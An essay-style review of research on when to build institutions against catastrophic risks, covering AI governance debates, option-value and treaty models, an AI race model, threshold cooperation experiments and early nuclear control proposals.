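MacAskill has since argued that some opportunities will expire soon. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect AI that can replace human researchers to produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. People and their institutions would not speed up to match. If the Cuban missile crisis had run ten times as fast, it would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Governments would face hard-to-reverse decisions faster than they could think them through, so anything that takes years to prepare would have to be ready beforehand.

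An obvious reply is that a superintelligence could prepare for us. If it is hostile, nothing else we do will matter, and if it is on our side, it can design better institutions than we can. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this argument for some problems, such as nanotechnology, which they expect to arrive late. But the argument fails for problems where the opportunity to act comes before a superintelligence can help.

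Outer space is their example of a precedent that may last. They expect governments to reach major new agreements on its use by around 2027, and the last significant one has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. Who may take resources from asteroids matters little in practice today. But if AI makes large-scale industry in space profitable, a country or company that got there first could turn a brief technological lead into lasting dominance. The rules in force then may be the ones governments agree on now.

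Other opportunities depend on procedures that take a fixed time. In 2020, the US regulator held a key meeting on authorising a Covid-19 vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that one cause may have been a rule requiring 15 days' notice of such meetings. A treaty has many such steps, and a superintelligent adviser can't make legislators vote before they are ready.

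The most interesting of MacAskill and Moorhouse's cases is a deal that depends on neither side knowing who will win. China and the United States could agree today that whichever of them first builds superintelligence will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Each would probably prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's future power and resources to a 20% chance of having everything. Once one side has won, it no longer has a reason to share. Waiting to find out who wins would therefore end the chance of a deal, even though Collingridge's dilemma makes it look sensible to wait for more information while control is still possible. Someone would still have to hold the winner to its promise, and MacAskill and Moorhouse claim only that a binding agreement is possible in principle.

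If early rules last, the mistakes in them can last too. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, gives the example of the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1984. Read literally, people could be jailed under it for sharing a password with their spouse or visiting non-work websites on an office computer. Chesterman also describes the United States falling behind in stem-cell research after lobbyists secured a moratorium in 2001. An outer space agreement with a similar flaw might stay in force until the 2080s.

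Cremer and Kemp are more worried about what fear does to governments. The US Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 2001, and its provisions broadly underpin today's American surveillance network. The danger of sudden nuclear war served to justify giving one person, the president, the power to launch the country's missiles. Cremer and Kemp call this tendency the "Stomp Reflex", and expect that the threat of human extinction would be the best excuse for it yet. They cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where governments used more emergency powers, even after allowing for the severity of the disaster. (That is suggestive at best, since governments that are already coping badly may be the ones that reach for such powers.)

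They also think Bostrom and Ord make extreme measures look necessary by dismissing the alternative, which is to stop developing the dangerous technology. For instance, after the United States tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War, a 1976 convention against hostile weather modification seems to have curtailed further research. They would put proposals for reducing catastrophic risk before assemblies of ordinary citizens.

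These arguments don't justify putting off every institution. A register of people who buy a dangerous machine gives a government much less power than a camera on every citizen, and a rule that expires does less damage if it turns out to be wrong. For example, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an agreement not to send settlement probes beyond the Solar System, at least temporarily. Governments could drop that rule at any time, but they might be unable to catch probes already launched.

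### Waiting for a crisis

Perhaps hurrying is futile, because governments won't act until something terrible happens. Chesterman writes that "major change in the institutions of global order requires crisis". The First World War led to the League of Nations and the Second to the United Nations, and the International Atomic Energy Agency followed Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) observes that the United States and China won't accept binding limits on AI, which they regard as the key to national advantage. A severe crisis could make inaction worse for them than cooperation. If so, the chance for a serious agreement will probably come after an AI disaster, and the task for now is to prepare.

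Their evidence comes mainly from three earlier crises. The financial crisis of 2007–08 produced the Financial Stability Board and stricter international rules on bank capital. All the major economies were in trouble at once, experts understood the cause, and central banks already had the authority to act. In 2017 the malicious software WannaCry locked more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. Britain reorganised its response to cyberattacks, but little changed internationally because no international body had jurisdiction. Covid-19 killed at least 19 million people, according to the estimate Wilkinson and colleagues cite, but led to few lasting international arrangements for dealing with similar threats. Governments argued over where the virus came from and competed for vaccines, and the World Health Organization had no enforcement powers.

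So the deadliest of the three crises produced one of the weakest international responses. It helped to have an institution that a frightened government could strengthen. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that crises speed up existing mechanisms but rarely create new ones, so their argument gives governments little reason to wait. They want governments to draft treaties in advance and to give AI safety institutes formal powers in an emergency. Their model is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which restricts a group of refrigerant gases. The United States had drafted it years before enough countries were willing to agree. They call this approach "second-best" because it would be better to agree before anyone gets hurt.

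The historical claim is also too strong as Chesterman states it. Chesterman cites the ozone treaty as a case of swift action, and climate change as a crisis that has prompted far too little action despite fairly clear scientific agreement. Governments also sometimes act after a scare, without a disaster. By mid-2026, concern about what new AI models could do in cyberattacks had led the Trump administration to set up a voluntary scheme for officials to examine frontier models before release.

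The crisis argument is reassuring only if the crisis comes early enough and is small enough to survive. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a limited AI disaster happens before an irreversible one, and a 50% chance that governments then respond with an agreement that works. Waiting would have a 30% chance of success, or less if the agreement takes years to put into force. Wilkinson and colleagues list loss of control over an AI system among the crises that could create an opening. That is plausible if people can still switch the system off, but otherwise the crisis is itself irreversible. Every crisis in their historical comparison left governments in charge, so the comparison is weak evidence about a crisis that might not.

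### World governance in the long run

Jebari and Adler give a more hopeful reason to think that this is not our last chance. They argue that several theories of international relations predict a "world system of governance", anything from a close union of states to a single world state. It would settle disputes and end military rivalry between the great powers, and the risk of extinction would fall because there would be less war and arms racing. If they are right, this is the mechanism that Thorstad found missing, and the risk will fall with time, provided that we survive until such a system forms.

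Realists hold that states care above all about their own security. Because nuclear weapons let even a small state destroy a large one, some realists concluded in the 1940s that states would have to submit to a common authority. Daniel Deudney, a more recent writer in this tradition, rejects a world state and proposes a system in which several separate authorities must agree before anyone can use the weapons.

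Constructivists think that ideas and identities also drive states. One of them, Alexander Wendt, argues that people and nations want others to recognise them as equals, that this recognition is never secure while others can withdraw it, and that only a world state could guarantee it. He guesses that one will emerge within about 200 years. Liberals expect trade, international institutions and democracy to reinforce each other until war becomes almost impossible, as it has inside the European Union. Jebari and Adler point out that world trade grew from about 25% of global output in 1972 to about 63% in 2022.

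Even if Wendt is right, "if we survive" is a large condition. At Ord's estimated risk of one in six per century, the chance of surviving two centuries is 69%, and the chance of surviving ten is 16%. Jebari and Adler admit that nobody can say for certain whether the new system will take centuries or millennia. They expect centuries because trade and international institutions have grown quickly over the past fifty years, but this is thin evidence. China and the United States have traded on an enormous scale while becoming more hostile to each other, and Chesterman thinks the legitimacy of international law may now be at its lowest point.

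Agreement between the schools also counts for little, because they predict different systems for different reasons and each has its dissenters. Among realists, John Mearsheimer argues that states will never entrust their survival to institutions, which merely serve the interests of the powerful, and that the oceans make it too hard for any one country to conquer the rest. Jebari and Adler give a good answer to the second point, which is that modern weapons cross oceans easily. They leave the point about institutions to others, though it is more damaging to a theory of peaceful union.

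Jebari and Adler have a stronger reply to Thorstad's claim that a world government would make little difference. Thorstad argues that the US government already has a motive to protect the 4% of humanity who live in its territory, so a government of everyone would have only about twenty times as much reason to prevent extinction. Jebari and Adler reply that the benefit would come from removing the rivalry that creates the risk, rather than from stronger motives. Spending is also not proportional to a country's share of the benefit. In the example of the asteroid telescopes, a country with a twentieth of the benefit spent nothing, rather than a twentieth of the cost.

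### Adaptation and resilience

For AI, there may be no single deadline to meet. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, classes AI with electricity and the internet as a powerful general-purpose technology, not a new species. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) later explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

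Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) take the position further in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They accept that AI could transform society, but argue that the slow pace at which people and organisations change will limit the speed of the transformation more than progress in AI capabilities will. On this view, society has longer to adapt than the pace of AI research suggests. It should use a broad range of defences and give a central place to the most neglected one, resilience, which is the ability to withstand harm and recover from it.

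MacAskill and Moorhouse also believe that human institutions are slow, but draw the opposite conclusion. The two sides disagree about whether the effects of AI have to pass through those institutions. A hospital that adopts AI must retrain its staff, change its procedures and satisfy its regulators, while a criminal can use AI to attack the hospital's computers without doing any of this.

WannaCry did not involve AI, but it is a useful test of whether slow adoption protects society. Microsoft had released a fix for the underlying flaw in March 2017, two months before the attack, but many organisations, including Britain's National Health Service, had not yet updated their systems. The attack spread in a day. Slow adoption may well delay harms that require millions of people to use a technology, such as mass unemployment, but it is little protection against sabotage, and can even make sabotage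 easier when organisations are slow to install fixes. On the other hand, ordinary maintenance would have prevented most of the damage, and Kapoor and colleagues think society neglects this kind of defence.

Resilience has an advantage when the deadline is unknown, because backup systems and spare hospital beds are useful in many different disasters. These measures also give a government fewer powers to abuse, and a country can start on them without waiting for an agreement with its rivals. Cremer and Kemp want researchers to study what makes societies vulnerable instead of looking for the one hazard that could kill everybody. But resilience also takes time to build. A country can't train cybersecurity staff in the week of an attack, and Kapoor and colleagues themselves say that adapting to advanced AI will require "dramatic institutional change". Resilience is also of no use against a disaster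 that leaves no survivors.

### Facts and values

Better evidence could in principle settle many of these disputes, including whether a limited AI disaster is likely to come before an irreversible one and whether governments can stop a dangerous technology without watching everyone. MacAskill and Moorhouse disagree with Kapoor and colleagues mainly about how quickly AI will change the world outside the laboratory, and the next few years should show who is closer to the truth. Wendt's prediction is also factual, but it won't be tested within the lifetime of anyone alive today.

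Other disagreements would remain even if everyone could forecast the risks perfectly. If everyone accepted that Bostrom's surveillance system would cut this century's risk from one in six to one in twelve, some people would wear the camera and others would refuse, without either group being mistaken about the facts. Bostrom thinks halting technological development would be "a catastrophe in its own right". Cremer and Kemp think a fair and sustainable society that lasted a billion years without major technological progress would hardly be comparable to extinction.

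People also disagree about how much weight to give those who are not yet born. Cremer and Kemp doubt that many share the view that a possible future life matters as much as an existing one, and they object to a small group of experts making policy on that basis. The dispute is partly about who should decide and partly about facts, because the enormous numbers of future people in these arguments will exist only if the risk eventually falls, which Thorstad questions. Someone who gives future people no weight may still want to hurry, since a catastrophe this century would harm people alive today and their children.

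## Models and experiments on acting before a threshold

A government that waits may learn how serious a danger is, but it may also lose the chance to act. Economists have studied this trade-off since the 1970s. Others have modelled treaties and technological races, where the best choice depends on what everybody else does. Experimenters have tested simple versions with volunteers playing for money.

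### Option value

The central idea comes from Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and from the economist Claude Henry, who published it the same year. Arrow and Fisher considered whether to develop an area of wilderness. Development cannot be undone, so it removes the chance to use anything people later learn about the wilderness's worth. Leaving the land alone keeps that chance, and economists call the value of keeping it quasi-option value. The OECD describes this value as the gain in information from delaying an irreversible commitment.

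Suppose a company wants to release a technology that will bring society $10 billion if it is safe. There is a 20% chance that it is unsafe and will do $30 billion of permanent damage. Releasing it now is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = $2 billion on average. If a year's delay cuts the benefit to $9 billion, releasing it next year is worth only $1.2 billion, so a government that ignores what it could learn in that year will approve it today. But if a year of tests would reveal whether the technology is safe, the government can wait and block it if it isn't, which is worth 0.8 × 9 = $7.2 billion on average. The quasi-option value is the $6 billion difference between waiting with the tests and waiting without them.

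In this example, irreversible harm favours early restraint. Spending can also be irreversible, which favours delay. The OECD mentions fishing fleets, which have little use except fishing. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) compares the environmental theory with later work by Dixit and Pindyck, who found a similar option value in business investment. Suppose an inspection agency, which is also an investment, costs $10 billion, has a 40% chance of being needed, and would then prevent $30 billion of damage. Building it now is worth 0.4 × 30 − 10 = $2 billion. If a year of research would show whether it is needed, waiting is worth 0.4 × (30 − 10) = $8 billion, provided that an agency built a year later could still prevent the damage.

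With catastrophic risks, both the harm and the spending are often irreversible, so the theory favours neither caution nor delay without numbers. The choice also depends on how people learn. Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time, whatever anyone decided about the land. That assumption is reasonable for research into how a virus spreads, but less so for questions such as whether inspectors can detect cheating, which governments may be able to answer only by sending some inspectors. In that case waiting teaches them little, and a small trial is better than either a full agency or none.

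### The price of a delay

Suppose the point of no return arrives with a constant hazard of h a year, and an institution takes L years to build. If governments wait w years before starting, the probability that the institution is working in time is

P = exp(−h(w + L))

With h = 0.10 and L = 4, starting now has a 67% chance of success, and starting in three years has a 50% chance. The delay lowers the chance by 17 percentage points, about a quarter of its original value. Preparation that cut the lead time from four years to one would exactly offset the delay.

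Suppose three years of research would settle whether the danger is real. Let q be the probability that it is, C the cost of the institution and V the loss the institution would prevent. Waiting for the research saves C if the danger is not real, but lowers the chance of success by 17 percentage points if it is. Waiting is therefore better only when (1 − q) × C is greater than 0.17 × q × V.

| Probability that the danger is real | Waiting is better if the institution costs more than |
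|---|---|
| 50% | 17% of the loss it would prevent |
| 10% | 1.9% of the loss |
| 1% | 0.18% of the loss |

If a catastrophe would cost at least a year of the world's output, or roughly $100 trillion, then even at a probability of 1%, waiting is worthwhile only for institutions that cost more than about $175 billion. An inspection agency would cost far less. A long ban on a very useful technology might cost far more, and so might a camera on every citizen if we count the loss of liberty. The calculation overstates the value of waiting because it assumes that research will settle the question on schedule, which it seldom does.

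The constant hazard is a strong assumption. If the point of no return were certain to come in exactly ten years, governments could wait three years without reducing their chance of success, but waiting seven would guarantee failure. Uncertainty about the hazard also matters. Someone who thinks h is equally likely to be 2% or 18% has the same average as before, but should expect a success rate of 70.5% from starting now and 57.7% from starting in three years. The delay lowers the success rate by 13 percentage points instead of 17, because there is plenty of time if the hazard is low, and an early start may well fail anyway if it is high.

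Early institutions may also be badly designed. Suppose a treaty drafted today has a 60% chance of containing workable rules, and one drafted in three years has a 90% chance. Starting now succeeds 0.6 × 67% = 40% of the time, and waiting succeeds 0.9 × 50% = 45% of the time. At this hazard, a three-year delay improves the odds of success if it raises the design's chance of working by a factor of at least 1.35.

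But this assumes that governments are stuck with their first attempt. If they notice the flaw after three years and can start again with the better design, the chance of success from starting now rises to 58%. Starting now is better than waiting if the chance that governments will be able to replace a bad first version is more than one in four. The people drafting the first version can make this more likely by including an expiry date or a compulsory review.

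### Treaties with nobody to enforce them

In these calculations, one decision maker acts for the whole world. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, asks what a treaty can achieve among separate countries when no outside authority can enforce it. In one of Barrett's two models, the members choose what is best for them as a group, while each outsider chooses what is best for itself. The treaty is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

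In a simple model of a pollution treaty, there are twenty identical countries. Cutting pollution costs a country $3.5 billion and benefits every country, including itself, by $1 billion. A treaty with four members is stable, since each member pays $3.5 billion and gets $4 billion. If one left, the other three would be paying $3.5 billion to get $3 billion, so they would stop making the cuts, and the country that left would be worse off than before. A fifth member would do better by leaving, because it nets $1.5 billion inside the treaty but would get $4 billion outside without paying anything, as the other four would continue their cuts. The treaty would still end up with four members if there were two hundred countries. With twenty, it produces a total gain of $66 billion, compared with $330 billion under full cooperation.

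Nearly all countries join only when there is little to gain. If each cut were worth $0.2 billion to every country, it would take eighteen members to make cutting worthwhile. Those eighteen would capture most of the possible gain, but the whole possible gain would be only $10 billion.

In Barrett's other model, the countries meet repeatedly, so they can punish a country that cheats by suspending their own cuts. Suspending cuts also hurts the countries doing the punishing, so they will be tempted to forgive the cheat and renegotiate. Barrett concludes from both models that such treaties can do little when many countries share the resource.

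The result depends on damage building up smoothly, so that one country's departure makes things only slightly worse, and on members being able to punish a departure only by ceasing to cut emissions. Real countries can impose other penalties. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) argues that a climate treaty has to enforce both participation and compliance. Trade restrictions could do this, but powerful ones may lack credibility and legitimacy, so Barrett prefers to split the problem into separate, linked agreements on individual gases.

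The model implies that many international environmental agreements will have few members or require little beyond what the members would have done anyway. This is consistent with countries signing many agreements. The FAO, the United Nations food agency, cites a 1991 count of more than 140, excluding those between only two countries.

### Races that reward carelessness

Participants in a technological race also have to decide how much time to spend being careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI is a success with probability s and a disaster otherwise.

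A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The larger μ is, the more winning depends on skill rather than on cutting corners.

Consider n teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. If one of them lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth s × e. Against that, the team wins about one time in n anyway, and in those cases its AI is now riskier, which costs ε/n. The team stops cutting corners when the two effects balance:

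s = μ / (e × n)

or at s = 1, if the formula gives more than 1. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%.

Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when each team knows only its own capability, and when every team knows the capabilities of all the teams. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster for μ = 1.

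| Teams and enmity | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

The figures support joint projects, which reduce the number of teams, and anything that makes a rival's victory less bad for the losers, such as a promise to share the benefits. However, having more teams sometimes lowers the danger. When skill matters much more than risk-taking (μ = 5) and teams know only their own capability, the chance of disaster at e = 0.5 falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five, because the best of five is likely to be good enough to win without taking risks.

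Surprisingly, the race is more dangerous when teams know about capabilities. When every team's capability is public, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the second team divided by e, the enmity between them. If the lead is 0.2 and enmity is at its maximum of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 and has a four in five chance of causing a disaster.

This result seems to count against putting evaluators inside AI companies if they reveal how capable each company is, but they could report on safety instead. In the model, teams can learn how capable their rivals are, but they cannot check how careful those rivals are or make an agreement that depends on it. The model therefore does not cover inspectors who confirm that every team is keeping to a safety standard without revealing who is ahead. Armstrong and colleagues do suggest that less hostile teams might agree to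 be more careful than the race would otherwise allow.

The model also assumes that one team wins everything, that each team makes a single choice, and that nobody can drop out or regulate the others. Under these assumptions, teams that all want to avoid a disaster can still make one likely. The model can't be used to estimate how long there is to stop a race.

### Slow adoption of a risky technology

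Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply the idea of option value to a whole economy and add a regulator. In their model, each of many sectors can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be disastrous. If so, the disaster happens at a random time, and some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back. The damage is proportional to how advanced the new technology has become.

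As years pass without a disaster, people become more confident that none is coming. Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20% probability of disaster and assume that a disaster, if one is coming, takes twenty years on average to arrive. By Bayes' rule, the probability falls to 8% after twenty quiet years and to 3% after forty. A planner acting for society as a whole should therefore let the least dangerous sectors adopt the technology first and the most dangerous ones last.

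In their numerical example, output from the old technology grows by 2% a year, half the sectors can't switch back to it after adopting the new one, and a disaster does damage worth one to five times a sector's output. Full adoption should take about forty years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost sixty if it improves by 3.8%. When the potential damage is large, adoption should be slower for a faster-growing technology, because a disaster would be worse and a short delay would sacrifice little of the long-run benefit.

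Private firms would move faster than this because they bear only part of the damage. A separate tax for each sector would correct this, but the government would need to know a great deal about each sector. Without that knowledge, it can keep the most dangerous sectors closed until the risk has fallen and let the rest choose for themselves.

The forty-year figure comes partly from the example's starting point. The two technologies begin equally good, so switching gains nothing at first, and with the slower-growing technology no sector should switch for about eighteen years. Someone who thinks the new technology is already much better would get a different answer. Acemoglu and Lensman say the numbers are hugely uncertain.

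The assumption about learning matters even more. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, as in Arrow and Fisher's, the information arrives whatever anyone decides. But if a technology reveals its dangers only when people use it widely, a decade of little use without harm doesn't show that it is safe. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption in a few sectors might then be a useful experiment, and that faster adoption may be best if regulation can prevent misuse. They also treat damage as lost output, which people can weigh against growth, so their model suits unemployment or disinformation better than extinction.

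### Games with a disaster at the end

Most laboratory work on these questions uses a game that the biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced in 2008 to simulate dangerous climate change. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, a later paper that reused the design, describes the rules. Six people each receive €40. In each of ten rounds, every player puts €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reaches €120 by the end, the players keep whatever they have left. If it doesn't, they lose everything with a probability that the experimenters announced at the start.

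If every player contributes a fair share of €20, each keeps the remaining €20 for certain. Milinski and colleagues tested ten groups of students at each level of risk.

| Risk of losing everything | Each keeps if all pay a fair share | Average if nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

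When the risk was 10%, refusing to pay was sensible. At 90%, cooperation was worth five times as much as doing nothing, but half the groups still failed. *Climate Change Negotiations Under the Shadow of History* (Banuri, Nguyen and Sergenti, 2025), which reviews this research, reports that some players adjusted their payments when they noticed others paying less than their share, and group totals fell. In the 90% groups, some players paid extra to make up for the free riders.

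Players in this game know when the disaster will strike, so they can wait to see what others do. *Immediate action is the best strategy when facing uncertain climate change* (2018) instead uses a mathematical model in which losses can occur in any round and more than once. Waiting succeeded only if players knew when they had to pay and could remove the risk altogether by paying. Otherwise, contributing early was better.

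### When nobody knows where the threshold is

A known threshold can solve the free-rider problem in Barrett's treaty model. If countries are doing just enough to avoid a disaster, any country that holds back will cause it and suffer with the rest. Countries then no longer benefit from free riding, and need only trust each other to do their part. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested the effect of uncertainty in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*. They found that uncertainty about where the threshold lay destroyed cooperation, while uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be made no difference.

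Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) then looked for the amount of uncertainty at which cooperation fails, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*. They recruited 500 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany and divided them into fifty groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer chips than the threshold, each member lost €15. Before buying, each student proposed a group target and pledged an amount, but neither was binding.

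In theory, an expensive chip is worth buying only if the range of possible thresholds is no more than 15.8 chips wide. The chip costs its buyer €0.95, after subtracting the €0.05 the buyer gets back. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in a range R chips wide, one more chip reduces the buyer's expected loss by €15/R, which must be at least €0.95 for the purchase to be worthwhile.

| Threshold | Width of range | Groups that avoided disaster for certain | Students who kept their pledge |
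|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 0 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 10 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 20 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 30 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 100 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

In the narrow range, the six groups that fell short of 155 still had at least a 30% chance of escaping. Groups beyond the dividing line had almost none. Yet even in the widest range, the students would have earned more by cooperating. Each would have gone home with €30 if all ten had bought every chip, compared with €20 if they had all bought only the cheap ones.

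An unknown deadline therefore gives a single cautious planner a reason to start early, but it lets each of several rivals hope that its own contribution won't be decisive. For AI, nobody has located a threshold even roughly, so fear of crossing one is a weak basis for an agreement. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that countries themselves need to punish those that don't cooperate, for instance through trade restrictions.

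### Warnings that arrive late

Scientists might reduce the uncertainty about a threshold as it gets closer. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested whether a warning that reduced the uncertainty would come in time to help. They gave 240 people at an Australian university $40 each and put them into groups of six to play ten rounds of a game like Milinski's. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120, while others knew only that it was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of the uncertain groups received a surprise announcement that narrowed the range.

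| What the group knew | Average total paid | Average chance of avoiding disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly $120 from the start | $119 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101 | 42% |
| Narrowed halfway to $84–$156 | $109 | 38% |
| Narrowed halfway to $108–$132 | $124 | 61% |

The vague warning did not help. The precise warning clearly increased payments, but with ten groups per condition, the improvement from 42% to 61% could easily be due to chance. Only two of the ten groups given the precise warning paid the $132 that would have guaranteed safety, although this was just $2 more per person than a fair share of $120.

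Uncertainty seems to do less damage here than in Barrett and Dannenberg's game, where groups facing the widest range had almost no chance of reaching the threshold. Part of the difference comes from where the ranges start. Here the threshold lies between $0 and $240, so a group that pays $101 has a 42% chance of having paid enough, whereas in their game it lies between 100 and 200 chips, so a group that buys 99 has no chance.

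A larger follow-up, Hurlstone, White and Newell's *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, complicates the finding. It assigned 750 people to 150 groups of five. When the threshold averaged 100 tokens, groups that knew only that it was between 50 and 150 did not contribute significantly less than groups that knew the exact figure. But when it averaged 150 tokens, groups that didn't know the exact figure did contribute less. Uncertainty may be most harmful when success already requires great effort, though one experiment isn't enough to establish that.

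Other groups started with a threshold range of 50 to 150 tokens and learned halfway through that the threshold was really around 150. They then contributed much more than groups that received no warning. But each player could give at most 4 tokens a round, so a group of five could raise only 100 tokens in the last five rounds. A group that had raised less than 50 before the warning could no longer reach 150. Hurlstone and colleagues conclude that a warning like this may help people avoid the danger they originally expected, but may come too late for them to avoid the nearer one it reveals.

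### Unequal players and binding votes

Real countries differ in wealth, and the effect on cooperation depends on where the inequality comes from. Banuri and colleagues describe an experiment by Tavoni and others in which the computer forced some players to pay heavily in the first three rounds and made others pay nothing. Fewer groups succeeded, though letting players announce their intentions reversed much of the decline. In another experiment, Milinski and colleagues assigned wealth at random, and inequality did no harm. The risk of disaster also differed, at 50% in Tavoni's experiment and 90% in Milinski's, so inequality may not explain the whole difference in results.

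Banuri and colleagues ran an experiment on blame. Volunteers first earned money by doing tasks, without knowing that their work also produced "emissions". Those playing rich countries could earn and emit more. The groups then bargained by online chat over who should pay to reduce the chance of a disaster, and half of the groups learned where the problem had come from. In those groups, the poor players paid less and the rich players made up the difference, so total payments hardly changed, but the conversations were more hostile. Arguing about responsibility can apparently change who pays without preventing agreement, at least when the argument lasts for one session.

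Talking generally helps, but it has limits. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (2020) found that groups did better when players could express their feelings and expectations. Committed free riders ignored these messages, and the improvement came from cooperative players who kept contributing even when their group had fallen behind.

Hauser, Rand and colleagues tried a stronger remedy in *Cooperating with the Future* (2014), an online experiment about decisions that affect people who can't take part in them. Five players shared a pool of 100 units, and each could take up to 20. If they took no more than 50 in total, the pool refilled for the next generation of five players. If they took more, later players got nothing. Most players took a sustainable amount, but when they chose individually, the pool was almost always destroyed within a few generations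 because a minority took too much. For example, if four players take 10 units each and one takes 20, the total is 60 and the pool doesn't refill.

In another version, each player voted for an amount and everyone received the median vote. With the same five preferences, the median is 10, the total is 50 and the pool survives. Groups that voted preserved the pool consistently. Voting restrained the greedy minority and reassured players who were willing to hold back if others did. It worked only when the result bound everyone. If three players are bound to take 10 each and the other two take 20 each, the total is 70 and the pool does not survive.

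This is encouraging for anyone designing institutions for future generations, because most players were willing to leave something for strangers without being persuaded. But the experimenters enforced the vote and supplied the institution, so the players never had to agree to set it up, which is where real attempts usually fail.

### From students to states

Governments have more at stake than the students in these games, who lose perhaps €20 if they fail. A government that signs a treaty may lose an election, an industry or a war, and its negotiators have to satisfy ministers and voters at home. Most of the games also leave out things that states have, including side payments, trade sanctions, spies and decades of dealings with the same neighbours. It isn't obvious whether these differences make cooperation easier or harder for states than for strangers at linked computers.

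The success rates are therefore poor forecasts. They are also imprecise, since five successes in ten groups are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 19% to 81%. Comparisons within an experiment are more reliable, because the groups differ only in the feature that the experimenters changed. Barrett and Dannenberg's students cooperated when, according to the theory, it was in their interest and mostly stopped when it wasn't, and the change came close to where the formula predicted. This is good evidence that the incentive is real, but historical cases are better evidence of how strongly it affects a foreign ministry.

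Researchers can sometimes recruit real decision-makers for their experiments. At the 2015 Paris climate conference, Bosetti, Weber and colleagues tested how policymakers and negotiators revised their expectations of warming after seeing forecasts from climate models. That kind of test is much easier to arrange than a game in which the same people have to decide how much to give up.

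## Earlier attempts: nuclear weapons, ozone, biology and pandemics

Since the Second World War, governments have faced choices like these outside the laboratory in trying to control nuclear weapons, ozone-destroying chemicals, germ warfare and pandemics. Biologists are now trying to stop the creation of an organism that nobody yet knows how to make. The people involved usually had some idea of how much time was left, but some were badly wrong.

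### The plan for international ownership of atomic energy

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr saw the danger of the atomic bomb before it existed. He met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Franklin Roosevelt in August, and urged both to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and open talks on joint control. They turned him down and kept the project secret. In September 1944, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran much of America's wartime science, advised that other countries could catch up within four years. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces the many proposals that followed.

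The destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 made drastic plans respectable, and Zaidi and Dafoe give several reasons why. People expected atomic bombs to wipe out cities in any future great war, and they had just lived through a war that ordinary politics had failed to prevent. Governments were already founding new bodies such as the United Nations. The scientists who had built the bomb had great prestige, and many of them campaigned for international control.

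In January 1946 the US secretary of state set up a committee, whose five consultants wrote a detailed plan in a little over seven weeks. Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, offered it as "a place to begin". They did not think inspections would be enough. A reactor that makes electricity also makes material for bombs, so an inspector would have to guess what a government meant to do with it. They proposed instead that an international Atomic Development Authority should own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant itself. Any country that ran such a plant would then be breaking the rules, whatever its intentions. The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that if one country seized those on its soil, the others would have a warning and plants of their own. (The consultants also believed that nuclear fuel could be "denatured"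 to make it useless for weapons, which turned out to be wrong.)

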